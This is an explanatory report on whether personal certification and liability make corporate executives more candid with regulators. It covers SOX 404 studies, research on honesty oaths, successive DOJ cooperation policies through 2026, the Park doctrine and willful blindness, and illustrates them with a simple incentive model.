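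Incentives seem to have affected whether companies reported weaknesses. Companies were less likely to report one if they needed to raise money from outside, were larger, or paid their auditor more for other services. They were more likely to report one if they had recently changed managers or auditors. New managers can presumably blame a weakness on their predecessors. However, some companies may have reported nothing because they hadn't detected their weaknesses, rather than because they were dishonest.

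*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examined what later happened to 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Only 134, about 20%, had reported material weaknesses in their controls beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 admitted to weak controls when they restated, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. The remaining 211 never did, though some may have had sound controls and made an honest mistake.

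The companies that had given a warning fared worse than those that had kept quiet, the opposite of what should have happened if the law worked as Congress intended.

| What happened after the restatement | How much more likely if the company had given a warning |
|---|---|
| The SEC took enforcement action | About 6% |
| Shareholders brought a class action | 5% to 10% |
| The chief executive or finance chief was replaced within a year | 15% to 26% |
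| The company changed its auditor | 6% to 9% |

These figures account for the size of the error, how long it lasted and how far the share price fell. The evidence on SEC action is weaker than the rest. The pattern also held among companies whose misreporting looked intentional, where one would most expect a regulator to punish silence.

The researchers' explanation is that a company that has admitted to weak controls cannot easily claim later that the errors were a surprise, so the admission helps shareholders who sue for fraud. Weber said in the UConn School of Business's *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015) that an admission also makes the SEC's case much easier. A written exception in a sub-certification letter creates the same problem for the signer.

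The turnover figures need some caution, because a board that learns of bad controls has good reason to replace the finance chief and might do so however the news came out. Rice and Weber found that companies reporting weaknesses are also more often in poor financial health, and such companies tend to lose executives and attract lawsuits anyway. The adjustments for such differences may not capture all of this. The finding that silence brought no extra penalty is harder to explain away, because it held on all four measures.

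To a finance chief who suspects that the company's stock records are unreliable, reporting the weakness looks riskier than keeping quiet, whether or not a restatement follows. If none follows, keeping quiet has probably done the executive no harm. If one does, the executive can still say that the problem came as a surprise, which would be impossible after a public admission.

That reasoning overlooks a large benefit of reporting a weakness. The company comes under pressure to fix it, and if it does so in time it may never have to restate. The study includes only companies that restated, so it leaves out both those that fixed a reported weakness in time and those that hid one and were never caught. It therefore cannot show whether companies are better off on average for admitting a weakness. It does show that once their accounts turned out to be wrong, the companies it studied received no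 leniency for having warned of a weakness earlier.

In a 2017 release from the American Accounting Association, a researcher named Ege suggested that a study of the link between control weaknesses and accounting fraud might explain why some companies are reluctant to report those weaknesses. An executive who is running a fraud will not want auditors to look harder at the controls, and signing a certification is unlikely to change that.

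### Whether signing itself makes people honest

Apart from the legal risk, signing might make people more honest by appealing to their conscience. For several years the best-known evidence for this was a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu and four colleagues, who claimed that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they sign at the bottom.

In the paper's first experiment, 101 people had five minutes to solve math puzzles for $1 each, then reported their own scores on a mock tax form, which the researchers could secretly check. Signing at the top supposedly cut the share of people who exaggerated from 79% to 37%. The paper reported a similar result in a second laboratory experiment. The third study covered 13,488 car insurance policies, and customers who signed at the top appeared to report driving about 2,400 more miles, a figure people have a reason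 to understate. Governments around the world tried the idea, which was cheap and easy to apply.

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six studies with 5,794 participants and found no benefit from signing first. Five of its seven authors had also written the 2012 paper. The last study repeated the original puzzle experiment with 1,235 people, enough to detect an effect less than a tenth as large as the one first reported, and found no effect. People did cheat in these studies, so there was dishonesty to prevent, but they cheated about as much wherever they signed.

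The replication team also noticed that, in the insurance data, the cars in one group had already been driven about 15,000 more miles, on average, than those in the other before the study began. Random assignment of so many customers should not produce a gap that large. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, posted evidence that somebody had fabricated the data. The journal retracted the paper soon afterwards, according to Retraction Watch's *Highly criticized paper on dishonesty retracted*.

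*Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023), a post on the same blog, then reported that a different person had tampered with the results of the puzzle experiment too. Eight rows of the spreadsheet were duplicated or out of sequence, and those eight showed a very large effect. Excel's record of the order in which it makes calculations indicated that somebody had moved rows by hand from one experimental group to another.

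The retraction removes the evidence about where to sign, but it leaves open whether people who sign are more honest than people who don't, which is closer to the question Sarbanes-Oxley raises. Kristal and colleagues explicitly made no claim about this. They did mention an experiment in Guatemala in which an extra signature prompt before a tax form did not raise more tax, though everyone still had to sign at the end.

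Several small experiments have compared signing with not signing. In *Collective Honesty?* (2021), 2 of 20 people who signed exaggerated their scores, compared with 9 of 23 who did not sign. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* (2021), future managers could sign an oath to tell the truth before a game in which they could deceive another player. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41%, which is borderline evidence that the oath worked. It reduced lies that harmed the other player much more than lies that benefited both. In several experiments in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (2023), participants were asked to type out a promise that their information was true. The promise reduced dishonesty, but a commitment to another person made no difference.

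*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of honesty oaths so far. In it, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money by sorting numbers and then paid tax on whatever income they chose to declare. Some saw no oath, and the others saw one of 21 versions. Ten versions significantly raised the share of income that people declared, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one nearly halved evasion.

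The wording of the oath mattered a good deal. According to IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*, the most effective oath specifically committed participants to reporting their income from the task honestly. The next best specified that misreporting income was forbidden. Appeals to morality or to responsibility toward others had surprisingly little effect. For two of the oaths, including the most effective, retyping the text worked better than ticking a box. The experts who helped choose the oaths could not predict which would work best, so legislators' intuitions about solemn language are probably unreliable too.

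These were small sums in an online game. *Payment integrity in government programs* (Duru, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on real businesses. Companies that sell to the US government through certain contracts pay a fee based on the sales they report each quarter, so they gain by reporting less. The agency that collects the fee randomly assigned 18,477 of them either to the usual online form or to one with a box at the top where someone had to type their name to attest that the figures were true.

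In the first quarter, the median company with the box reported $445 more in sales than the median company without it, and the agency collected an estimated $1.59 million more in fees. The idea for the box came from the retracted 2012 paper, but the trial's result doesn't depend on the discredited data, because the paper compared two places to sign while the trial compared signing with not signing.

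The estimated gain was $357 in the second quarter and $619 in the third, but by then sales figures varied so much that both could have been chance. Duru and colleagues suggest that the box may have lost its novelty, though the effect may also have continued in data too noisy to show it. The possibility that the effect faded is a reason for caution about a certification that the same person signs every quarter for years.

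The trial also could not establish why the companies reported more. Typing a name may have made people feel guilty about underreporting, or it may have made them think the government was checking. Nobody audited the reported sales, so the higher figures are only indirect evidence that reports became more accurate.

These experiments are reasonable evidence that a specific attestation reduces some small, private dishonesty, at least at first. That result is hard to extend to a chief executive whose fortune depends on the company's share price, and who signs a document that lawyers have drafted and dozens of people have reviewed. Participants in the laboratory and online experiments also already knew the truth about what they were reporting, such as how many puzzles they had solved or how much they had earned, and only had to decide whether to admit it. A chief executive often has to find out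 the truth first, and none of these experiments tested whether signing makes people investigate more thoroughly.

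## When does the Justice Department charge individuals?

Prosecutors who investigate a large company depend heavily on the company's help. Its lawyers can read employees' email and question the people who wrote it, while prosecutors with a subpoena may receive millions of documents and no guide to them. Since 1999 the Justice Department has offered cooperation credit to companies that investigate their own misconduct and hand over the facts, including facts about their own people. That credit can mean a smaller fine or no charges.

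Companies have good reason to accept the bargain, because a conviction can shut a drug maker out of Medicare or a defense contractor out of government work. But the bargain offers nothing to the executives involved. The lawyers who interview them represent the company, and the company can tell prosecutors what they say.

Even when a company names someone, the Justice Department's general rules say prosecutors should charge that person only if they expect the admissible evidence to be enough for a conviction. The company's cooperation mostly affects how strong that evidence is and how senior the people it implicates are.

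### How much the company must hand over

Suppose a maker of heart pumps discovers that its staff hid malfunctions from the FDA. An engineer altered the figures on a vice president's instructions, and the chief executive received an email about it but never replied. The Justice Department has changed its policy over the years on how much such a company has to reveal about these three people.

In a 1999 memo, Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general, listed factors for prosecutors to weigh when deciding whether to charge a company. An article from the Federal Bar Association (2018) describes the memo as the department's first significant effort to guide that decision. One factor was the company's willingness to help investigate its own agents. Prosecutors could consider whether it had identified the culprits, including senior executives, and whether it had given up the confidentiality of its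 lawyers' work. No single factor was decisive, so the heart pump company could name the engineer, say little about the other two and still hope for some credit for cooperating.

For the next decade, the debate was mainly over confidential legal advice, which companies complained they had to surrender to avoid indictment. In 2008 the department told prosecutors to stop asking for it. Since then, credit for cooperation has depended on disclosing facts. To earn it, the heart pump company has to reveal what the engineer did, but it can withhold its lawyers' interview notes.

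Sally Yates, a later deputy attorney general, tightened the requirements for cooperation credit on September 9, 2015. Her memo required a company to provide all relevant facts about every individual involved before it could earn any credit. The heart pump company would now get none if it held back the email to the chief executive. The National Law Review's *Yates Memo* (2016) lists this requirement as the first of six steps. Yates also told prosecutors to focus on individuals from the start of an investigation, and not to let a company's settlement protect its executives except in extraordinary circumstances. She had the department's manual rewritten to match, according to ACC Docket's *Listen to What the DOJ is Telling You*.

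In November 2018 her successor, Rod Rosenstein, relaxed the rule. A company seeking credit in a criminal case had to identify everyone "substantially involved in or responsible for" the crime. Rosenstein made the change because investigations were dragging on while companies chased minor participants whom nobody would charge. But it also let a company's lawyers argue that a chief executive who had ignored one email was not substantially involved. Senior people often contribute to misconduct by failing to react to it, so the looser wording probably helped them more than it helped the engineer.

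On October 28, 2021, Lisa Monaco removed the word "substantially" from the 2018 wording, which she argued was confusing and left companies too much discretion over whom to name. Companies again had to disclose all non-privileged information about everyone involved, whatever their position or seniority.

Monaco's second memo, in September 2022, was mostly about speed. Global Investigations Review's *Cooperating with the Authorities* explains that a company now had to hand over important evidence about individuals promptly after finding it, or it could lose some or all of its cooperation credit. Monaco also told prosecutors to try to finish their cases against individuals before or when they settled with the company. Delay can easily let an executive escape prosecution, because the government normally has only five years to bring federal charges. The memo also had prosecutors examine how companies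 pay their employees when judging their compliance programs, according to Jenner & Block's *Deputy Attorney General Announces Revisions to DOJ's Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies*.

### The policy now in force

The present policy began with a memo of May 12, 2025, *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime* (Galeotti, 2025). Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, told its prosecutors that their first priority was to prosecute individual criminals. They were to favor cases involving senior people, demonstrable loss or obstruction of justice. He treated companies much more gently, warning against overreach that "punishes risk-taking and hinders innovation", limiting most settlements to three years, and having his staff review existing ones to see whether they could end early.

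On March 10, 2026, the department extended this approach to all its criminal cases except antitrust. Companies fall into one of three tiers. The last column of the table uses an example in which the federal sentencing guidelines recommend a fine of $40 million to $80 million.

| Tier | Which companies qualify | What they get | Fine in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part I | Those that report their own misconduct, cooperate fully and fix the problem, with no aggravating circumstances | No prosecution, but they must give up their profits from the crime and compensate victims | None |
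| Part II | Those that cooperate fully and fix the problem, but whose report did not meet every condition or whose case has aggravating circumstances | A non-prosecution agreement of under three years, no outside monitor, and 50% to 75% off the low end of the range | $10 million to $20 million |
| Part III | All others | Whatever prosecutors decide, with no more than 50% off | $20 million or more |

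In a non-prosecution agreement, the department promises not to charge a company as long as the company keeps the agreement's terms. Prosecutors can refuse to offer even this agreement in an especially bad Part II case. They can also let a company off entirely despite aggravating circumstances, such as severe harm or widespread misconduct.

According to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), the new policy is a little harsher than the Criminal Division's version of May 2025. That version gave Part II companies a fixed 75% reduction and counted earlier offences against a company only if they were similar and less than five years old. Now any criminal case or settlement in the past five years counts, and a similar one counts however old it is. The Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* (updated July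 21, 2026) sets out the same three tiers.

To cooperate fully with the Department of Justice, a company must still inform on individuals. The *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, the May 2025 text on which the department modeled its new policy, requires all relevant facts about everyone "involved in or responsible for" the misconduct, regardless of seniority. The company must attribute each fact to a specific source rather than give a general account of events. It must also tell prosecutors about evidence they haven't asked for and make employees available for interviews, though employees keep their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. The law firm Robins Kaplan sums up the department's current approach as "Individuals First".

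Rosenstein's qualifier may have returned in 2026. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes the duty as covering individuals "substantially involved" in the misconduct. Faegre Drinker's *The Department of Justice Introduces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes it more broadly, as covering all relevant facts about the individuals involved. Cleary Gottlieb considers the definition of cooperation largely unchanged. If the narrower wording applies, the heart pump company again has an argument for leaving out its chief executive.

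The company's duty to fix the problem also affects managers who did nothing criminal. Under the May 2025 text, the company should discipline both the people responsible, including those who failed in oversight, and those with supervisory authority over the area where the crime took place. This resembles the Park doctrine, because a manager can be penalized for having authority over that area. But the employer imposes the penalty, and no proof in court is required.

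### What the bargain does for candor toward regulators

The policy rewards candor toward prosecutors, and candor toward a regulator alone is usually not enough. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* quotes a new clause under which disclosures made only to federal regulators "generally do not qualify" as self-disclosure. If the heart pump company confesses only to the FDA, prosecutors may consider that when they assess its cooperation, but the company loses the promise of no prosecution. It also has to tell the Justice Department, reasonably promptly and before there is an imminent threat that the government will find out anyway.

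A careful lawyer will therefore advise the company to tell the FDA and prosecutors at the same time. But if the company isn't ready to talk to prosecutors, the lawyer has a reason to delay telling the FDA too, since the FDA may pass on what it learns and so disqualify the company from Part I.

The policy also offers little to the person who has to decide whether the company reports. Suppose the heart pump company's chief executive did reply to the email, and told the vice president to keep quiet. Reporting the matter could save the company $20 million or more and send the chief executive to prison. In 2024 the Criminal Division started a pilot program that offered non-prosecution agreements to guilty individuals who came forward with new information, but it excluded chief executives and finance chiefs. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to use junior offenders' information to prosecute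 senior ones, but it leaves the people who control what a company tells its regulator with no comparable offer.

Junior employees can change this calculation. The department pays rewards for some tips about corporate crime. If an employee complains both internally and to the department, the company can still qualify for Part I, but only if it reports as soon as reasonably practicable and no later than 120 days after the internal complaint. An executive who conceals such a complaint takes the risk that the employee has told someone else. That risk is probably a stronger reason to disclose than the discount on the fine, at least for an executive with something to hide.

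### How the policy is working so far

It is too early to say much about the new policy's results. In July 2026 Campus Eye Management, a New Jersey optometry business, became the first healthcare company to avoid charges under the policy, Law360 reported in *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy*.

The department has meanwhile reorganized the prosecutors who bring these cases. Willkie's *DOJ's Newly Established National Fraud Enforcement Division Announces New Structure* (2026) describes a new division that expected to have about 500 lawyers and staff by late August. It took over several units of the Criminal Division's Fraud Section, including health care fraud and corporate enforcement, and the rest of that section became the White Collar and Corporate Enforcement Section. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reports that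 an October memo told the new division's prosecutors to follow the department-wide policy. They must also "place great weight" on whether a corporate fraud case involves government programs, threats to national security or immigration offences (Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*). An executive who misled a safety regulator could fit those priorities but would not be an obvious target.

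Some observers doubt that the department applies its rules evenly. In November 2026, CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* reported on what observers call a pattern of interventions in pending corporate criminal cases by Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official. *The 'war on fraud' is targeting the wrong crimes* (McQuade, 2026), a column, argues that the department is spending its shrinking resources on the wrong people and cases. A caption published with the column noted that the department had dismissed corporate cases it had already investigated and charged. If companies come to believe that lobbying senior officials can get a case dropped, they have less reason to give prosecutors evidence against their executives in exchange for leniency, and prosecutors will have fewer individuals to charge.

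### Executive Order 14294 and the Park misdemeanor

President Trump signed Executive Order 14294 on May 9, 2025, three days before Galeotti's memo. It mainly concerns regulations, the rules that agencies write under authority from Congress. The order disfavors criminal enforcement of "criminal regulatory offenses", which it defines as federal regulations enforceable by a criminal penalty (Federal Register, 2025). It gave agencies a year to list every such offense and the mental state each requires, and it strongly discourages prosecuting any offense not on a list. It exempts immigration, national security and defense.

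Congress wrote the Park misdemeanor into a statute, so on a literal reading most of the order does not apply to it. Prosecutors charged John Park over the Baltimore warehouse under the FDCA's own ban on holding food in insanitary conditions, and they could bring the same case today without citing a regulation.

The order may reach further than its literal reading, though. One sentence calls strict liability offences "generally disfavored" without mentioning regulations, and the Supreme Court case the order quotes was about an antitrust statute. Many FDCA violations are also defined partly by regulations. A drug counts as adulterated under the statute if its maker departs from current good manufacturing practice, much of which is set out in FDA regulations. If prosecutors charged the head of a drug plant over skipped sterility tests, defence lawyers would argue that the charge enforced a regulation.

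They could not get it dismissed on that ground, because the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The order instead influences an agency's earlier decision about whether to refer a case to prosecutors. It asks agencies to consider the harm, the possible gain to the defendant, the defendant's expertise, and any evidence that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, responded in mid-2025 with a short notice that largely repeats these factors. The factors differ from the FDA's own criteria for Park cases, which do not require knowledge. But the expertise factor counts against drug and food executives, who can hardly claim that their industry's rules surprised them.

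Changes in staff may matter as much as the order. For decades the Consumer Protection Branch, part of the department's Civil Division, handled many criminal FDCA cases. The department broke it up in 2025 and moved its criminal work to the Criminal Division. Galeotti's memo includes FDCA violations among the Criminal Division's ten priorities, but his examples are equipment for making counterfeit pills laced with fentanyl and the unlawful distribution of opioids, which are very different from a chief executive's liability for mice in a warehouse. These changes will probably make Park prosecutions even rarer, especially against officers who didn't know about the violations.

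The department is taking a similar line on AI. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programs at companies that develop or use what the administration calls Super Intelligence. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo creates no new legal obligations and that unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself make anyone criminally liable. Prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness, neither of which the Park doctrine requires. They will also consider how well a company's leaders seem to understand and control the risks, and may give credit for a program that catches a problem early enough for the company to fix and report it.

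### Signing for the compliance program

Companies that settle with the department usually promise to improve their compliance programs, which are the training, checks and reporting channels meant to keep employees within the law. In March 2022 Kenneth Polite, then head of the Criminal Division, said he wanted chief executives and chief compliance officers to certify at the end of a settlement that their company's program worked.

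Glencore, a Swiss commodities trader and mining group, was the first company to agree. In May 2022 it pleaded guilty to bribing officials in several countries and manipulating fuel oil prices, and agreed to pay US authorities more than $1.1 billion. The bribery plea required its chief executive and head of compliance to certify, shortly before the agreement ended, that the company's anti-corruption program met the plea's terms and was reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations. The form stated that the certification was a material statement to the federal government, so an officer who knowingly signed a false one would risk up to five years in prison under the general law on false statements.

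Polite presented the requirement as a way to strengthen compliance officers. An officer who has to sign can insist on seeing the audit reports and can refuse to sign until somebody fixes the problems they identify. Many compliance officers objected that they would be personally exposed for a program whose budget they did not control. Requiring the chief executive to sign too partly answers that objection, because the chief executive controls the budget.

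But "reasonably designed" is a lenient standard. An officer could truthfully sign after a year in which the program had missed several bribes, as long as the design was sensible. The signer learns a lot about the program while preparing to certify it, but the government receives only the conclusion. The government would learn more if officers also had to list the program's known failures.

Later settlements used similar certifications. Galeotti's memo and the May 2025 policy neither require them nor rule them out, so it seems prosecutors can still ask for them case by case. They will have fewer chances to do so, because a company that avoids prosecution under Part I signs no multi-year agreement and therefore has no certification due in its final month. Galeotti's preference for shorter settlements and early endings also reduces how long a chief executive has to be concerned about signing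 one.

### Who faces charges when a company settles

Every Justice Department policy since 1999 has emphasized charging individuals, but in most corporate settlements prosecutors have charged none. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 that let companies avoid conviction. Prosecutors charged anyone at the company in only about a third of those cases, and most of those charged were middle managers rather than top executives. Garrett's data end before the Yates memo, so they cannot show whether its stricter rules helped.

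They also need careful reading because in some cases nobody senior had committed a crime, and in others the evidence was too thin or the person was abroad. The government's 2007 tally of 214 convicted chief executives and presidents looks very different, but it covered frauds at companies of every size, including small ones whose head had run the scheme. In a large company, the head seldom handles the false document, and the people who do are easier to convict.

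**Volkswagen** fitted about 590,000 diesel cars sold in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. When independent tests showed that the cars polluted far more on the road, the company's staff gave regulators false technical explanations for over a year. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. That year judges sentenced James Liang, an engineer, to 40 months in prison and Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan and helped to mislead regulators, to seven years. Prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but he was in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. The case shows that prosecutors will charge a company's top executives when they think they have the evidence, although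 so far only people well below that level have served time in America for the deception.

**Boeing** is a harder case because it is less clear who knew what. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about flight control software on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a criminal fine of about $244 million. The settlement stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

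Prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. Their best-known evidence was a message he had sent a colleague in 2016, after the software surprised him in a simulator: "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him they had expanded the software's role, and that the company and the government had made him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

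The case shows a weakness in relying on whoever spoke to the regulator, though the verdict doesn't prove that the scapegoat argument was right. Forkner was responsible for telling the agency about the software, and by his own account he was one of the last to learn how it worked. No senior executive had to sign for what he told the agency, so prosecutors had no statement to the regulator from anyone above him that they could test.

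In November 2025, a judge reluctantly dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the government's request, after a second settlement. The only sanction against the company's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, came from the SEC. In 2022 he paid $1 million, without admitting or denying the agency's findings, to settle claims that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety after the first crash.

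## Does personal liability make executives disclose more or learn less?

Personal liability can do either, depending on what the law punishes. If the law punishes only executives who knew of a hazard, a stronger threat encourages those who already know to report it but discourages everyone else from finding out. If the law also punishes executives who carelessly failed to look, they can no longer protect themselves by staying ignorant. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this works and how easily the threat can fail.

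### Reporting a hazard and looking for one

Suppose the chief executive of a battery maker knows that the company's new home battery can catch fire. Staying silent lets the launch go ahead, which is worth $20 million to the executive in bonuses and share gains. Call this gain G. Telling the regulator means giving it up. But if the executive stays silent, there is a chance q that the truth comes out and the executive is punished. The personal loss from punishment, L, is $50 million, a figure that puts a price on prison, fines and a ruined career together. Silence pays if

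G > qL

At q = 0.1, silence costs the executive $5 million on average, which is less than the $20 million gain, so the executive is better off staying silent. The average cost rises to $25 million at q = 0.5, which makes disclosure the better choice. The break-even point is q = 0.4.

A few months earlier, nobody knows whether the battery is dangerous. The executive can order a free test, which will find a hazard with probability 0.2. The table gives the expected cost of each choice at q = 0.5.

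| What the executive does | Cost if the law punishes only knowledge | Cost if the law also punishes careless ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, and reports any hazard | $4 million | $4 million |
| Tests, and hides any hazard | $5 million | $5 million |
| Does not test | Nothing | $5 million |

The $4 million is the expected loss from a 20% chance of giving up $20 million. The $5 million is the 20% chance of a hazard multiplied by the $25 million average cost of silence. If the law punishes only knowledge, the executive skips the test, and the regulator hears nothing even though nobody has lied. If it also punishes careless ignorance, the executive runs the test and reports the result.

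In the model, executives care only about their own average costs, the test is never wrong, reporting a hazard protects the executive completely, and careless ignorance is as likely to bring punishment as knowing silence. The last assumption is doubtful, because a test that nobody ran leaves no incriminating email. If the chance of punishment for careless ignorance is only 0.3, not testing costs $3 million on average, less than the $4 million cost of testing, so the executive again skips the test.

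A free test is worth running whenever that chance is above 0.4, however rare the hazard. But real tests cost money and delay launches, which makes rarity matter. In the example, the executive will accept a personal cost of at most $1 million to run the test. If the chance of a hazard were 2% instead of 20%, the limit would be $100,000. Executives therefore have the least reason to look for rare hazards, which may include some of the worst.

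A stronger threat can even leave everyone knowing less. Suppose the law punishes executives only for hazards they knew about, and the test results, whatever they show, would also help the company's engineers, which is worth $2 million to the executive. At q = 0.1 the executive runs the test, because hiding a hazard would cost only $1 million on average. At q = 0.5 the test would cost $4 million on average, more than the $2 million benefit, so the executive cancels it. The regulator doesn't hear about a hazard in either case, but under the weaker threat the engineers know about it, and one of them might fix it or tell somebody.

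### The government's case for the Park doctrine

The Justice Department has defended the Park doctrine on similar grounds. In the DeCosters' appeal, it argued that the doctrine gives executives a "robust incentive" to find out about lawbreaking at their companies, as quoted in Venable's *Strict Liability for FDA Crimes* (2017). The department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2017) relied on the duty that *Park* places on officers to look for violations. Barnes & Thornburg's *Prison Sentence for Responsible Corporate Actors Upheld* quotes the federal prosecutor whose office brought the case as warning that officers could not escape by claiming ignorance or by saying they had delegated the job.

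The DeCosters faced much the same choice as the battery executive. They knew that their barns were contaminated, and they could have tested the eggs. Company policy was to send eggs from contaminated barns for pasteurization, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Response in Opposition to Appellants' Petition for Panel Rehearing*, but the DeCosters generally neither did that nor tested the eggs. They also knew what to do about salmonella. Food Safety News' *Government Wants to be Able to Jail Egg Executives* reports the government's argument that they had taken a wide range of precautions in Maine in the 1990s and had hired poultry disease specialists there. Skipping the egg tests would have protected them if the offence had required knowledge that the eggs were contaminated, but liability under Park does not require that knowledge.

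An executive's incentive to look for hazards depends on whether *Park* is a strict liability offence or a demanding form of negligence. Suppose the battery test now catches only half of all hazards. Under a negligence rule, an executive who runs the test is not liable for hazards it misses, so testing costs $2 million on average and not testing costs $5 million. Under strict liability, the executive is also liable for the missed hazards, so testing costs $4.5 million, barely less than not testing. Executives therefore gain much more from testing under a negligence rule, which is a practical argument for Judge Gruender's reading of *Park*, in addition to the argument from fairness.

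Prosecutors' choice of defendants weakens the incentive further. Michael Blume, who wrote the Venable piece, had supervised the DeCoster case at the Justice Department. He expected more prosecutions of responsible officers after it, but thought it would be surprising to see one against an executive who neither knew of the crime nor was involved in it. The department gave much the same impression in its brief to the Supreme Court. It dismissed the fear that innocent executives would go to prison in large numbers, and pointed out that the judges in the two other recent cases with jail terms had stressed the defendants' own conduct. Marc Hermelin's judge, for example, had spoken of greed, abuse of power and recklessness.

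These assurances make the doctrine fairer, but they are hard to reconcile with the argument about incentives. If prosecutors bring Park charges only against executives who knew about a hazard, an executive who hasn't yet looked for one is safer not looking.

Park also contradicts the model's assumption that reporting protects the executive. If there is a 10% chance of punishment even after a full report, reporting the battery hazard costs $25 million on average, the same as hiding it. If the chance is higher, reporting costs more than hiding.

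### Willful blindness

An executive who deliberately avoids learning the truth may still count as knowing it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one, copied everything except its cosmetic features, and sold the copies to an American company. It also hired a lawyer to check that its design infringed no American patents, but did not tell the lawyer it was a copy. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the product.

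SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew its customers were infringing a patent. The Court held that willful blindness was enough, which meant that Pentalpha had to have believed the fryer was very probably patented and taken deliberate steps to avoid finding out. Pentalpha had bought its sample in Hong Kong, where the fryer carried no American patent markings. Its chief executive held many American patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lacked the markings. The justices could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

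The Court rejected the lower court's looser test, under which deliberate indifference to a known risk was enough. This makes the doctrine much less useful against executives who don't look. The battery executive thought there was a 20% chance of a hazard, which is not a high probability, and only failed to order a test. Those facts meet neither requirement. The result would be different if engineers had reported three fires in the laboratory and the executive had cancelled the next test and told them to stop emailing about it. Because willful blindness covers only people who almost know, a rule that requires knowledge still protects an executive who never asked.

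*Global-Tech* was a civil case, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law, where nearly every federal appeals court already accepted it. An older case it cited, *Spurr v. United States* (1899), raised a problem similar to executive certification. A statute made it a crime for a bank officer to willfully certify a check when the customer didn't have enough money in the account. The Court said an officer acted willfully if he purposely stayed ignorant of whether the money was there.

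Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover it. He doubted that the two are always equally blameworthy, and asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying is as bad as one who arranges the lie. He also thought the doctrine was unnecessary, since a jury can often infer actual knowledge from someone's efforts to avoid proof. Even so, an executive who signs a certification after turning away people who could have contradicted it takes a serious legal risk.

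### When a company is punished for policing itself

Companies face a similar problem. American law has traditionally held a company liable for its employees' crimes however hard it tried to prevent them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, showed that this can discourage a company from monitoring its staff. Monitoring deters some offences, but it also makes the government more likely to learn of the rest and penalize the company for them.

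In their numerical example, five employees break the law if the company doesn't monitor them, and the government catches each offence with probability 1/5, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to 1/2, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The company therefore does better not to monitor, and raising the fine increases that advantage. Monitoring can make detection more likely because it creates evidence, as when a securities firm records its brokers' telephone calls and prosecutors can use the tapes against it.

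Sometimes monitoring does reduce the expected fines, but by less than the harm it prevents. In another of their examples, it cuts the number of offences from five to two and raises the chance of detecting each one from 1/5 to 1/3, so the company expects to pay two-thirds of a fine instead of a whole one. If the fine is three times the harm from one offence, the company's saving equals the harm from only one offence, although monitoring has prevented three.

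Arlen and Kraakman propose basing part of the penalty on whether the company did its duty to monitor, investigate and report. A company that did so would pay a much smaller penalty, but still enough to cover the harm, adjusted for the chance of being caught. This also makes internal rules more believable. Employees have less reason to doubt that a company will listen to its tapes and report what it hears if it would face a heavy penalty for not doing so.

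Punishing careless ignorance applies the same idea to an individual, because the penalty then depends on whether the executive looked. It has the same weakness, since a court has to decide how much looking was enough. Executives will do too little if the court demands too little, and waste money on tests if it demands too much. Arlen and Kraakman still prefer a badly defined duty to ordinary strict liability, which may produce no monitoring at all.

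### When individual penalties add to corporate ones

Kraakman (1998) explains that it matters little whether the law holds the company or the executive liable if both can pay and can easily bargain with each other. A company that expects a fine can write a contract that recovers the money from whoever caused it, and an executive who expects a fine can ask for higher pay. Either way, they share the cost as they choose, and both have reason to avoid it.

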